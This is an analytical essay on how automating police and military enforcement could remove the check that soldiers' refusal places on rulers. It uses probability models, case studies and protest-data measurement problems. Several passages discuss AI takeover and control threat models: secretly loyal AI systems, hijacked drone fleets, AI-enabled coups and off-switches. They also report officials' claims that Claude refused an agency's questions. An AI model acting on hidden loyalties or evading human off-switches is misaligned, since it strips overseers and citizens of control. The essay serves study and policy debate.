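Remote-controlled turrets come closer to replacing a person at the scene. In 2022, the Associated Press reported that Israel's army had installed them at two places in the occupied West Bank, including Hebron, where they could fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. Software tracks the target, but a soldier chooses it and decides whether to fire. The soldier is safe from stones and cannot hear anyone pleading with him, so a crowd loses two of its usual ways of affecting him. But he can still refuse, and his commander still needs someone to operate the turret.

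Ground robots have done even less. New York's police tested a wheeled security robot in the Times Square subway station for several months from September 2023. It recorded video but could not climb stairs or arrest anybody, and officers accompanied it. In 2016, Dallas police used a bomb-disposal robot carrying an explosive charge to kill a single gunman who had already shot several officers. Officers steered the robot and set off the charge.

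There is no well-documented case of a government using a machine that decides for itself to gas, shoot or seize protesters. Autonomous systems therefore do almost none of the physical crowd control in 2026, although they already handle many of the alerts, matches and deletions that come before it. The limits are partly practical. A drone can drive people out of a square with gas, but they can return when it clears unless someone holds the ground. Arresting an unwilling person means gripping and lifting them without serious injury, often while their friends pull the other way.

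Iran's crackdown in January 2026 is a good test of how far machines can replace people, because the government's survival was at stake and it had drones, extensive surveillance and control of the networks. Despite these tools, it still needed large numbers of men willing to shoot.

### Weapons that choose their targets

Killing is easier to automate than arresting, because a weapon only has to find a target and hit it. Armed forces have gone further than police in automating killing. In 2021, a United Nations panel reported that drones able to attack without a connection to their operator had been used in Libya's civil war, but it did not establish that any of them had chosen a human target unaided. As A News notes, public information often does not show how much humans were involved in a particular attack.

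A person's formal approval may also mean little. In *Losing the Loop*, an essay from the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) describe how the human role gradually changes. At first people make the decisions and software supplies analysis. As the software takes on more, people become supervisors with little time to question the options it ranks for them. Eventually they influence decisions mainly by designing and authorising the system beforehand. The people who could refuse are then engineers and senior commanders, who may never learn whom the weapon hit.

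*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six AI systems used for policing, surveillance or military targeting in six countries. One recurring weakness was that users did not follow the procedures for human oversight, which made that oversight ineffective. The cases include Lavender, which Israel's army has used to suggest bombing targets in Gaza. The magazine +972 reported in 2024 that officers often spent only about 20 seconds on each suggestion before approving it. The army disputed this and said analysts had to check every target independently. If the report is right, the officers kept the power to refuse but had too little time or information to use it.

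The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Commanders could exercise that judgment when they decide to deploy a weapon, without anyone approving each attack. Annett and Giordano interpret the directive more strictly, stating that it requires human involvement whenever the department's forces use AI-based systems.

International rules are no stricter. Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover arms such as mines and blinding lasers. A review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding agreement. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that government experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it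 should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief called this a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross said the conference had missed an opportunity.

Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules on these weapons soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel, which are among the countries with the most advanced military technology, opposed the plan. The convention works by consensus, so a single government can block a decision.

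Even a binding agreement might not protect protesters. The convention, as amended in 2001, covers armed conflicts but excludes riots and other internal disturbances. Unless negotiators write a new protocol with a wider scope, a government could accept strict limits on autonomous weapons in war and still develop them for its police without violating the treaty. Human rights law and national laws on the use of force would still apply, but they restrain governments least where courts are weak.

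### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the United States, the most prominent refusal over military AI in 2026 came from a supplier. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, would not let the Department of Defense use its products for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic said that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that the company's restrictions could endanger military operations. According to *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (Guariglia, 2026), an article for the digital rights group EFF, the government began threatening to penalise the company in February. In March, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

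The courts have reached opposite results under the two laws. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority thought it reasonable to worry that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail.

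The government feared that Claude itself, as well as Anthropic, might refuse to cooperate. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's note on the ruling, says officials gave evidence that Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency. They warned that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an active operation. The court's majority accepted that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain operations even if the company had no access to the model after delivery, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains.

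The case concerned military contracts, and none of this shows that the department planned to use Claude against protesters. But a government may treat a machine's capacity to refuse as a defect, and can replace the supplier much as China's commanders replaced Xu Qinxian in 1989. Guariglia supports Anthropic's right to set limits but objects to leaving people's protection from surveillance to private companies, and wants Congress to legislate instead. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government urged the judges on 18 November to deny the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

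## The argument that machine enforcement removes a check on rulers

Machines still do little of the physical work of stopping a protest, but several writers have asked what would follow if they did most of it. Their argument has four premises:

1. Mass protest wins partly because soldiers and police can refuse to act against it.
2. Machines reduce the number of people who must agree before a government can use force.
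3. Machines obey whoever controls them.
4. Nothing else replaces the check that rulers escape when refusal no longer matters.

If all four claims are true, rulers could crush or ignore protests that would once have brought them down. There is good evidence that protests tend to succeed when soldiers and police refuse orders, but it is much less clear how often the refusal decides the outcome. The claims about machines rest more on reasoning than on records because they mostly concern systems that do not exist yet.

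### Three versions of the argument

Human Rights Watch (2012) made part of the argument in *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. It warned that they would lack the human qualities that provide "legal and non-legal checks" on killing civilians in war. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* (2014) applied the idea to policing. It pointed out that even hardened troops can turn on a leader who orders them to fire on their own people, and argued that a leader with autonomous weapons would not have to fear this.

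The weapons might deter protest without being fired. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) cites the philosopher Peter Asaro, who notes that fear of the police and army is often enough to keep people from protesting. He thinks the threat of automated violence could keep tyrants in power in the same way.

Kulveit and colleagues treat refusal as one of several ties between a state and its citizens, and they think it could be lost without any ruler planning it. Governments automate to keep up with rival countries and to save money. They may also want automated officials and soldiers because these don't take bribes, build up their own power or challenge orders out of conviction. For a while the result might look like good government, with less crime and better public services. Kulveit and colleagues also expect a state with advanced AI to predict unrest and stop it before it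 puts any pressure on the government, in which case soldiers and police would never receive an order they could refuse.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar make the most sweeping claim, arguing in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that one person could seize a country without persuading anyone to help. Their scenario assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts and robots that can fully replace soldiers, and they acknowledge that both would need capabilities far beyond those of 2025. People could still strike or refuse to cooperate, but the new ruler could replace them with AI workers, and could even replace the people who had supported him.

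These claims require very different amounts of automation. A few hundred armed drones might be enough to frighten a crowd, whereas Forethought's worst case needs machines that can do most of a country's work. The writers also make different assumptions about obedience. Human Rights Watch emphasises that machines would feel no compassion. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI officials to obey only "if successfully controlled". Forethought says obedience depends on how people design the systems, and much of its paper is about how to design them differently.

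### The guardianship dilemma

Rulers have always faced what political scientists call the guardianship dilemma, which is that a force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him. If he keeps the army weak or fills it with relatives, he lowers the risk of a coup but may lose to a rebellion or a large crowd. In *Crafting the Dictator's Military*, Paine describes a choice between an army personally loyal to the dictator and a professional one that is better at repressing threats from outside the regime.

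An army can also betray a ruler without seizing power. Paine, in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, argues that this is the main reason dictators fear competent armies. Such an army often survives a change of government intact, so its officers have little reason to save the ruler from a popular uprising. Egypt's generals in 2011 are an example.

McMahon and Slantchev (2015) argue in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, against the usual reasoning, that a strong external threat can make an army more loyal, because officers who overthrow a government must then defeat whatever enemy it was facing. This probably applies less to peaceful protest, because officers who expect to get along with the next government don't have to defeat the crowd after they abandon the ruler.

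Obedient machines would ease the dilemma because a ruler could build a stronger force without arming thousands of men who might want his job. The machines would also have no careers to protect under his successor. He could then drop the coup-proofing measures that weaken an army.

A ruler who automates his army still needs people to write the software, hold the passwords and maintain the machines. Forethought warns that a company executive could make AI systems secretly loyal to himself, and that this might go unnoticed until he ordered them to act. A hacker might also take over many systems at once if they shared the same flaws. Like Paine's professional officers, engineers who could easily work for the next government would have little reason to save the present one. The ruler would have fewer people to fear, but he might be unable to check their work.

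### A model of refusal

A simple model with invented numbers shows how the number of people affects the chance that refusal will stop a crackdown. Suppose that 100 officers each supply 1 per cent of a government's capacity for force, and that a crackdown fails if it loses at least 41 per cent. Each officer refuses with a probability of 0.2, whatever the others do. The chance of failure is

$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_{k=m}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

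where $n$ is the number of officers, $p$ is the probability that each refuses, and $m$ is the smallest number of refusals that stops the crackdown. With $n = 100$, $p = 0.2$ and $m = 41$, the answer is about one in a million. On average 20 officers refuse, and the number almost never rises as high as 41. A large force can easily absorb scattered refusals, even when one officer in five won't cooperate.

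If machines that run themselves replace 90 of the officers, the government loses only 10 per cent of its capacity when all ten remaining officers refuse, so the crackdown can continue. Refusal can no longer stop the crackdown once machines supply 60 per cent of capacity, because the remaining 40 officers are too few even if they all refuse. A ruler therefore doesn't have to automate his whole force. Forethought makes a similar point about coups, some of which have succeeded with only a few battalions because the plotters could keep other units from intervening.

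Suppose instead that people have to direct the machines, and that ten officers each control a tenth of the capacity. The crackdown then fails if five of them refuse, which happens about 3 per cent of the time. That is tens of thousands of times more often than with 100 officers, because a few unusual decisions matter more in a small group. Partial automation can therefore give each remaining person more power.

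But a ruler can choose ten people far more carefully than he can choose an army. If he screens them until each has only a 0.02 probability of refusing, the chance of failure falls below one in a million.

### When officers copy one another

The model so far leaves out bandwagoning among soldiers. The simplest way to add it is to have every officer copy the first one to decide. That officer refuses with a probability of 0.2, so the whole force refuses 20 per cent of the time and otherwise obeys. Each officer's chance of refusing is unchanged.

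The table shows the chance that a crackdown fails if officers never copy one another, if they do in half of crackdowns, and if they always do.

| Force | Never copy | Copy half the time | Always copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 officers | 0.0001% | 10% | 20% |
| 10 officers who each direct a tenth of the capacity | 3% | 12% | 20% |
| The same 10 after screening | Below 0.0001% | 1% | 2% |
| 90 self-running machines and 10 officers | 0% | 0% | 0% |

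Imitation raises the all-human force's chance of failure the most, from one in a million to one in five. It adds less for a small group, which already had some chance of failing through coincidental refusals. It adds nothing where machines run themselves, because too few people are left to follow the first refusal.

If this is roughly right, the chance that one soldier's refusal will spread protects a crowd more than the average soldier's conscience does. Machines would replace many of the people who might refuse and many of those who might follow them. The few remaining officers might work in separate control rooms, where it would be harder to learn what the others had done.

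The model exaggerates what machines can do because it treats all capacity as interchangeable. If drones can clear a square but only the ten officers can hold it, the officers can stop the crackdown by refusing, even though they supply just a tenth of the force.

### Human forces have often obeyed

Replacing soldiers with machines removes little protection from citizens if soldiers usually shoot when ordered to. Iran's forces killed thousands of people in two nights in January 2026, and no major unit is known to have changed sides. On 16 March 1968, American soldiers killed between 175 and 500 people in the Vietnamese village of My Lai, most of them old men, women and children. *Military AI* (Probasco and Jang, 2025) recounts that a helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed several times to help villagers and confronted the lieutenant in charge. His intervention reduced the killing but fell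 far short of preventing it.

Supporters of autonomous weapons also argue that machines would not kill out of fear or anger. Frightened or furious police do cause some of the deaths at protests, and obedient machines might avoid those. But when a ruler deliberately orders a massacre, only disobedience can stop his forces from carrying it out. Human Rights Watch concedes that soldiers and police sometimes commit terrible abuses, but says that people can also respect others' rights, and often do.

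An unreliable check can still influence a ruler who has everything to lose. If each crackdown has an independent 20 per cent chance of collapsing, as in the model with full imitation, a ruler who orders five has a 67 per cent chance that at least one will collapse. He may prefer to make concessions early.

The objection is strongest for governments whose forces already rarely refuse orders. In Iran, machines might change the outcome of a crackdown very little. They would matter more in a country that relies on conscripts with friends and relatives in the crowd. If obedient machines became cheap, many more governments could have enforcers with few ties to the public, as Bahrain does with its foreign recruits.

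### People the machines still need

A government with a large fleet of machines would still depend on some people, and each group could refuse something.

| People | What they could refuse to do | How a ruler might get round them |
|---|---|---|
| Commanders | Approve or pass on orders | Give orders to the machines directly |
| Remote operators | Steer, aim or fire | Screen them, or buy machines that need no operator |
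| Arresting officers and guards | Seize and hold people | Use fines and ankle tags, or kill people instead |
| Technicians | Charge, repair and update machines | Hire foreigners and keep spare machines |
| Suppliers | Provide parts, software or computing power | Stockpile, change supplier or compel them |

How much protection a refusal offers depends partly on how quickly it takes effect. A police line that lets a crowd through can end a crackdown within minutes. If technicians walk out, machines already charged and loaded may keep operating for hours or days. A supplier who stops sending updates may make no difference for months. Technicians and suppliers could therefore do more to stop a government from building a force of machines, or from maintaining it for years, than to save a particular crowd.

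The mechanics and engineers who keep the machines running may also not know what they are contributing to. A mechanic who repairs a drone can't tell whether it will be used to patrol a border or gas protesters, while a policeman with a baton can see whom he is about to hit. But a ruler can replace a rifleman more easily than one of the few engineers who understand a complicated system.

Suppliers have already refused military work, as Anthropic did in 2026, but governments can punish them or turn to a competitor. Forethought recommends that companies write limits on use into their contracts, because a government can't change such terms on its own. These limits would offer little protection where the government owns its suppliers or can ignore the courts. Forethought also recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent providers, mainly so that no single company can control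 the whole force through hidden loyalties. But having several providers would also make it easier for a ruler to do without one that refuses.

Opponents could also sabotage the machines. Protesters might block their cameras or jam their signals, and an insider might disable them. Sabotage could work even where no officer is in a position to refuse orders. But it depends much more on skill than on numbers, so it would give the public as a whole little extra leverage. Ten good hackers might stop a drone fleet that 100,000 marchers could not. The security flaw they exploited could also let someone plotting a coup take over the fleet.

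### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Engineers could also build machines that refuse orders. Probasco and Jang imagine a drone above a future massacre like My Lai that could recognise unarmed villagers and tell the soldiers to stop. They call it a coach if the soldiers can ignore it, and an enforcer if they can't, for instance because it threatens to shoot them. In 2025 they considered such a drone plausible but not yet possible. The worry about protest is the reverse, that humans will no longer restrain the machines. Probasco and Jang also see signs that Russian and Chinese leaders might use technology to avoid relying on lower-level soldiers.

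Forethought wants developers to train AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and wants independent groups to test them in a wide range of situations. More tentatively, it suggests that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens. Only human soldiers could then respond to a domestic uprising, and they could still refuse. The United Nations Human Rights Committee took a similar position in 2020, saying that governments must never use fully autonomous lethal weapons to police an assembly. Human Rights Watch wants a new treaty that would also cover peacetime policing.

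In the model, an AI that can refuse might be a stronger check than human officers. Ninety machines that run the same software and receive the same order will probably all make the same decision. If the software has a 20 per cent chance of refusing, the crackdown has a 20 per cent chance of failing. Refusal does not need to spread from one machine to another.

However, a ruler can test in private whether software would carry out a massacre, then order engineers to change it if it wouldn't. He cannot find out as reliably what his soldiers would do, and their decision might depend on how big the crowd is or on who refuses first.

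The law may also permit what the ruler wants. A government with a compliant parliament can ban demonstrations and authorise force against anyone who attends. An AI that obeys national law would then help to clear the streets, whereas a human soldier can refuse a cruel order even if it is legal.

In a constitutional crisis, people may disagree about what the law is, and Forethought sees problems with each way of settling it. If an AI follows the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, those people have too much power. If it defers to a committee, the committee could use it to stage a coup, and if it relies on its own reading, someone may find an unforeseen loophole. Forethought mainly advises testing as many difficult cases as possible beforehand. It also warns that a leader could use AI to write legal arguments that persuade the machines to comply.

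Many armed forces would not want machines that judge their orders. A mistaken refusal in wartime could cost lives, and American officials cited this danger in their dispute with Anthropic. Forethought expects the pressure to cut corners to be greatest when a country is at war or fears war.

### Building human vetoes back in

Governments could instead require more people to approve what machines do. Forethought proposes that separate officers each command a small group of autonomous weapons, or that several people approve any large operation, perhaps with a court able to block it. It also suggests an off-switch that people can operate remotely and that does not depend on the AI's judgement.

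Such rules could give a few people a great deal of power. Suppose that three officials must all approve a crackdown and that each independently refuses with a probability of 0.2. The crackdown then fails 49 per cent of the time. If the ruler can screen the officials so that each refuses with a probability of only 0.02, it fails 6 per cent of the time. The rule therefore protects citizens only if someone else chooses the officials, such as a court or a parliament that includes the opposition.

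Forethought accepts that a determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. It argues that they would still help, because other powerful people might resist their removal and some leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. Its recommendations are for democracies. A dictator who already controls the courts and the army has little reason to adopt them, and dictatorships are where citizens most often have to rely on protest to remove a ruler.

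### Strikes while the economy needs workers

Workers could still put pressure on a government that used obedient machines to clear any street, because it would need people to keep hospitals open, load ships and run power stations. When Serbian coal miners went on strike in 2000, for example, armed drones could not have dug the coal in their place.

How long strikes keep this power depends on which jobs are automated first. Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose leverage once employers can replace workers with AI. If a government automates its police long before its mines and hospitals, citizens could lose the protection of police who refuse orders but still be able to stop the economy. Unions and professional associations would then matter more to protest movements, and rulers would have more reason to suppress them. Strikes offer less protection in countries that depend on oil, because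 a small, well-paid workforce can bring in most of the government's revenue.

Strikes would also become harder to win, even if the economy needed just as many workers. Surveillance makes it easier to find organisers, and obedient enforcers can arrest them or guard those who keep working. A ruler who no longer worries that his army will refuse to break a strike can wait to see whether the strikers run out of money before his government does.

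## How the success and defection figures would behave

Researchers already calculate the share of protest campaigns in which security forces defect and the share that succeed. If machines took over enforcement, both figures would probably change, but neither would reliably show how much leverage citizens had lost. A defection rate of zero can mean that citizens are powerless or that the ruler is afraid to test his own forces. The success rate could rise even as protest became a weaker check on governments.

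### The missing denominator

The defection rate should fall towards zero as machines replace soldiers and police, because fewer people could defect. But it would also be zero if thousands of officers obeyed orders to shoot, or if the ruler never gave such an order because he expected them to refuse. Officers who obey today might refuse in a later crisis, but machines would keep obeying whoever controlled them. A ruler who does not dare give the order is under pressure from his citizens even though nobody has defected.

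The published rate can't separate these situations because it divides the number of campaigns with a defection by the total number of campaigns. To learn how willing enforcers are to refuse, researchers would need a different denominator:

$$\text{refusal rate} = \frac{\text{people who refused}}{\text{people ordered to act against the campaign}}$$

The main datasets do not appear to record how many people received orders. The table uses invented numbers to show what researchers could infer if they knew this number.

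| What happened | People ordered to act | Refusals | Highest plausible chance that each would refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers obeyed | 10,000 | 0 | 0.03% |
| A few operators steered machines | 20 | 0 | 14% |
| Machines needed no operators | 0 | 0 | Unknown |
| The ruler gave no order | 0 | 0 | Unknown |

The last column gives the highest plausible chance that any one person would refuse, which is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$ if $n$ people decide independently. If each person had that chance of refusing, there would be only a 5 per cent chance that nobody refused. Ten thousand obedient officers are therefore much stronger evidence of loyalty than 20 obedient operators. But if all 10,000 copied the first officer to decide, there was only one independent decision, and the highest plausible chance of refusal would be 95 per cent.

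Rulers also choose which orders to give. *Repressive agent defections*, a formal model from 2019, analyses when a leader can avoid defection by using repression to distort his agents' beliefs about how likely he is to lose power. If rulers mostly give orders they expect their forces to obey, refusals will be rare even in an army that would refuse to carry out a massacre.

The defection rate might not fall immediately. Suppose half the world's autocracies automate their police and people there stop protesting. The remaining campaigns would all take place in countries with human enforcers, who might defect as often as before. In that case the rate would stay the same, even though half the autocracies no longer faced the risk of defection it is meant to measure.

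The people whose refusal matters may also change. One drone operator walking out could remove as much force as a hundred riflemen doing so, but a researcher coding cases for large-scale breakdowns in obedience might not count one resignation. Engineers and suppliers don't belong to the security forces, so researchers would have to record their refusals separately.

### One hundred grievances

The success rate depends on which campaigns begin as well as on how they end. In a hypothetical example, 100 grievances are each serious enough that people would try to remove their government if they thought they had a chance. At first, 40 lead to campaigns and 14 of those succeed, a success rate of 35 per cent. After governments automate enforcement, only ten of the 100 lead to campaigns, in the places where enforcement is weakest, and four succeed. The success rate has risen to 40 per cent, but the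 number of successes has fallen from 14 to four.

The average success rate can rise without any campaign's chances improving. Suppose that ten of 40 campaigns faced weak enforcement and four of them won, while the other 30 faced stronger governments and ten of them won. If the 30 no longer start, the average rises from 35% to 40% because only the easier contests remain. The opposite selection effect occurs when easier mobilisation adds weak campaigns and lowers the rate.

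Automation could also lower the success rate or leave it unchanged, depending on how protesters respond.

| Situation | Campaigns | Successes | Success rate | Successes per 100 grievances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 40 | 14 | 35% | 14 |
| People protest as often as before | 40 | 6 | 15% | 6 |
| Half the campaigns no longer start | 20 | 7 | 35% | 7 |
| Only the easiest campaigns start | 10 | 4 | 40% | 4 |

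The success rate seems most likely to fall soon after governments automate their security forces, while people still judge their chances by what happened to earlier movements. After several movements lose, those with the worst prospects may give up, and the rate could recover. Someone who looked only at the rate might wrongly conclude that movements had learned to overcome automated forces.

### Stopping protest before it starts

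Governments can also prevent campaigns that people still want to start. In *Preventive Repression*, Dragu and Przeworski (2018) argue that authoritarian leaders stay in power mainly by having specialised security agencies stop opponents from organising. Preventive repression includes surveillance, censorship and arresting organisers. In March 2011, for example, after signs that the opposition planned a march, Zimbabwe's authorities deployed riot police and arrested organisers, and no march took place (Andirin, Neggers and colleagues, 2025, *Surveillance of Repression*).

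Prevention also depends on security agents who may act against the ruler's interests. In Dragu and Przeworski's model, these agents can use their position to demand more influence or enrich themselves, and opportunities for corruption make the ruler less likely to stay in power. Using software instead of agents to flag organisers might remove some of this weakness, though whoever controlled the software could still be corrupt.

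Dragu and Lupu (2020), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, model what happens when the same technology helps both sides. The government chooses how much effort $r$ to put into prevention, and the opposition chooses how much effort $p$ to put into organising. In their worked example, $r$ is also the chance that the government stops a movement from forming, and $p$ is the chance that a movement which does form brings the government down. The government's chance of falling is therefore $(1-r)p$.

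Effort costs the government $r^2/2t$ and the opposition $p^2/2t$, where $t$ is the level of technology. Better technology makes effort cheaper for both. Each side does the best it can given what it expects from the other, which leads to

$$r = tp \qquad \text{and} \qquad p = t(1-r)$$

The government prevents more when it expects a stronger opposition, while the opposition organises less when it expects more prevention. Solving the two equations gives

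$$r = \frac{t^2}{1+t^2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad p = \frac{t}{1+t^2}$$

The table applies these formulas to five levels of technology.

| Technology ($t$) | Movements prevented | Success rate of those that form | Government's overall chance of falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% | 24% | 22% |
| 0.58 | 25% | 43% | 32% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 1.73 | 75% | 43% | 11% |
| 3 | 90% | 30% | 3% |

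Better technology makes the government more likely to fall until the level of technology reaches about 0.58. Beyond that, it makes the government safer, but the success rate keeps rising until the level reaches 1. The success rate is 43 per cent at both 0.58 and 1.73, although the government's chance of falling is two-thirds lower at 1.73. Dragu and Lupu warn that researchers who study only movements that have already formed will underestimate how much technology helps governments.

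Facial recognition probably helps governments much more than protesters. In a version of the model where technology makes only prevention cheaper, the success rate always drops as technology improves. The government's overall chance of falling is the square of the success rate, so it drops proportionally faster. If the success rate halves from 50 to 25 per cent, the government's chance of falling drops from 25 to about 6 per cent.

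These percentages come from equations chosen for simplicity and are not forecasts. More generally, better technology always leads to more prevention in the model, while the success rate of the remaining movements can rise or fall. The model has no separate soldiers who might refuse orders, but Dragu and Lupu note that rulers must pay their agents and risk being disobeyed. Machines that reduced the wage bill or the risk would make prevention easier.

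### Evidence that prevention works

Secret police offer a partial test, because preventing opposition is their main job. *Preventing Dissent* (Choulis, Escribà-Folch and Mehrl, 2024) compared protest levels in 111 non-democratic countries between 1962 and 2010, allowing for lasting differences between countries and for worldwide changes from year to year. Countries had less protest when they had secret police. The estimated difference was larger than the fall in protest in South Africa after its first multiparty elections in 1994.

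This doesn't prove that secret police caused the difference, because rulers may create secret police along with other controls. The estimate was also less precise when the comparison stayed within a single regime. Repression can also provoke people, and Choulis and colleagues cite research finding that Polish communities exposed to secret police officers under communism were more likely to protest.

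Chin, Song and Wright (2022), in *Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships*, studied whether rulers' personal control of their security forces makes campaigns less likely to start. They measured control by five signs, such as whether the dictator promotes officers for loyalty and has created a paramilitary force loyal to him. Major nonviolent campaigns began in 3.8 per cent of the years they studied. A one-standard-deviation increase in personal control reduced that risk by 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points, or more than a third.

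In July 1995, police in Turkmenistan broke up protests of a few hundred people before they could grow into an uprising. Campaign datasets that require 1,000 participants would omit these protests, so the government's victory would not lower the success rate.

The two studies don't agree completely. When Choulis and colleagues accounted for secret police, personal control had no clear effect on protest. But they measured all anti-government protest, while Chin and colleagues looked only at major campaigns. Together, the studies make it plausible that how security forces are organised affects which protests happen, but neither tests automated enforcement.

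Some rulers could prevent protest but choose to allow it. Slantchev and Matush (2019) use another formal model in *The Authoritarian Wager* to argue that rulers who can repress completely will shut politics down, while those with moderate capacity may allow open opposition. If automation moves rulers from moderate to complete capacity, campaigns could disappear from their countries even where they once had a reasonable chance of winning.

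Violence at protests may fall as well. *Preventing and Responding to Dissent* (2016) used rainfall to separate the effects of protest and repression on each other in African provinces and American states. Where governments practised preventive repression, protest had no significant effect on how much repression followed. A later correction revised the African estimates but not the substantive conclusions. Dragu and Lupu add that killings may decline partly because governments prevent protests from happening, so fewer deaths would not necessarily mean that people were freer.

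### Concessions without a campaign

A government can also prevent a campaign by giving people some of what they want. In February and March 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world, King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, benefits and jobs, including 60,000 posts in the Interior Ministry, which runs the police. Activists had called for a "day of rage" on 11 March, but police filled the streets of Riyadh and almost nobody protested there. The king was plainly responding to the danger of unrest, but it is hard to know whether the money or the police did more to keep people at home.

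Campaign datasets don't record concessions of this kind because they cover only campaigns that took place. The next table shows two cases with identical campaign figures but very different outcomes for the 100 grievances.

| Situation | Campaigns | Successful campaigns | Concessions without a campaign | Grievances that brought some result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 40 | 14 | 20 | 34 |
| Later, if rulers fear protest less | 10 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
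| Later, if rulers fear protest more | 10 | 4 | 50 | 54 |

The later success rate is 40 per cent whether rulers fear protest less or more. If they fear it less, people start fewer campaigns because they see no point in trying. If they fear it more, many people don't need to campaign because governments have already met their demands.

Automation seems more likely to reduce such concessions, because a ruler who doesn't worry that soldiers and police will refuse orders has less reason to compromise early. Xu's finding that welfare spending grew more slowly where Chinese police completed their surveillance system sooner fits this. But officials there may have had other reasons for their spending, and no dataset of protest campaigns would show the drop in concessions.

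### Waiting for enough campaigns

Campaigns are too rare for the success rate to give an early warning. If the true rate fell from 35 to 20 per cent, researchers would need about 138 finished campaigns from before the fall and another 138 from after it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Ninety-six nonviolent campaigns began in the 2010s. At that pace, collecting the later 138 would take more than 14 years, or about 57 years if prevention cut the number of new campaigns by three-quarters.

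Coding the data adds a further delay. The newest public NAVCO list of whole campaigns ends in 2019, and the disloyalty dataset that Dahl and colleagues published in 2026 ends in 2013. A government could buy and deploy a fleet of drones before researchers had finished coding the protests of the previous decade.

### What researchers could track instead

Some measures could show a change in enforcement before enough campaigns had ended to show it in the success rate, but each has weaknesses that governments would have reasons to exploit. Andirin and colleagues found that violently suppressing protests predicted international sanctions, but preventing them did not. In 2021, for example, the United States imposed sanctions on Cuba after its forces attacked protesters in July, but not after security agents prevented another protest in November by confining dissidents to their homes. A measure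 that counts only visible violence gives governments the same incentive to prevent protests quietly.

| Measure | Existing data | How a government could distort it |
|---|---|---|
| People who must consent to a crackdown | No direct count known | Add officials who approve everything |
| Enforcers per head of population | Police and military staffing figures | Move staff to contractors, militias or other ministries |
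| Share of enforcement steps done by machines | No count of the share known | Have someone press a button without checking anything |
| Success at a given level of participation | NAVCO and the Major Episodes of Contention data | Break up crowds early or publish false estimates of their size |
| Concessions to threatened protest | No systematic record known | Present spending already planned as a concession |

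The number of people who must consent to a crackdown is the closest measure of what automation threatens. Researchers could define it as the size of the smallest group able to carry out a crackdown if everyone else refused. They would need to know who can unlock weapons, activate machines and override other officers, information that governments usually keep secret. Chin and colleagues' ratings of personal control are a partial substitute because they show whether a dictator chooses his commanders. But the ratings end in 2010 and don't measure how many people he needs for a crackdown.

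Staffing figures are much easier to obtain. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime collects police numbers from governments, and the World Bank publishes estimates of armed forces personnel. A fall in these numbers might be an early sign of automation, but it could also follow a peace agreement or a budget cut. The figures also leave out many people who help governments control the public. Romania's secret police had 450,000 informers by 1989, according to a source that Choulis and colleagues cite. *Functionaries of Repression*, a 2025 study, examines another omitted group, civilian bureaucrats who take part in repression and sometimes defy orders. Changes within one country are therefore more informative than comparisons between countries. A fall in staff numbers most strongly suggests automation when spending on surveillance and drones rises at the same time.

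Researchers could begin estimating the share of steps done by machines from government contracts, as Beraja and colleagues did in China. The Carnegie Endowment's index lists countries that use AI surveillance, but it doesn't measure how much they rely on it. An average over all the steps could also mislead, because people who refuse a single essential step can still stop a crackdown. Researchers should report which essential steps still need people, and how many, as well as the overall share.

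Comparing campaigns of similar size would make weak campaigns less likely to distort the trend in the success rate. NAVCO and the Major Episodes of Contention data both include participation estimates, so researchers could ask whether crowds of, say, 1 to 2 per cent of the population win less often than they used to. But each size group would contain few campaigns, and the comparison would still omit movements that never formed. The success rate also depends on the dataset. The one Chin and colleagues used includes nearly three times as many nonviolent episodes as NAVCO 2.0, many of them little-known failures.

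Researchers could use the freedom of assembly ratings from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project that surveys country experts, to judge whether campaigns are missing because people can't organise. Andirin and colleagues point out that such ratings appear at most once a year and do not separate prevention from suppression. They built a monthly index for 2010 to 2019 that is meant to separate the two, using travel and security alerts from a risk management firm. They reason that a highly preventive government blocks any protest it can see coming, so the protests that do happen tend to be surprises. The main version of the index marks a government as preventive in any month when the alerts gave no advance warning of a protest.

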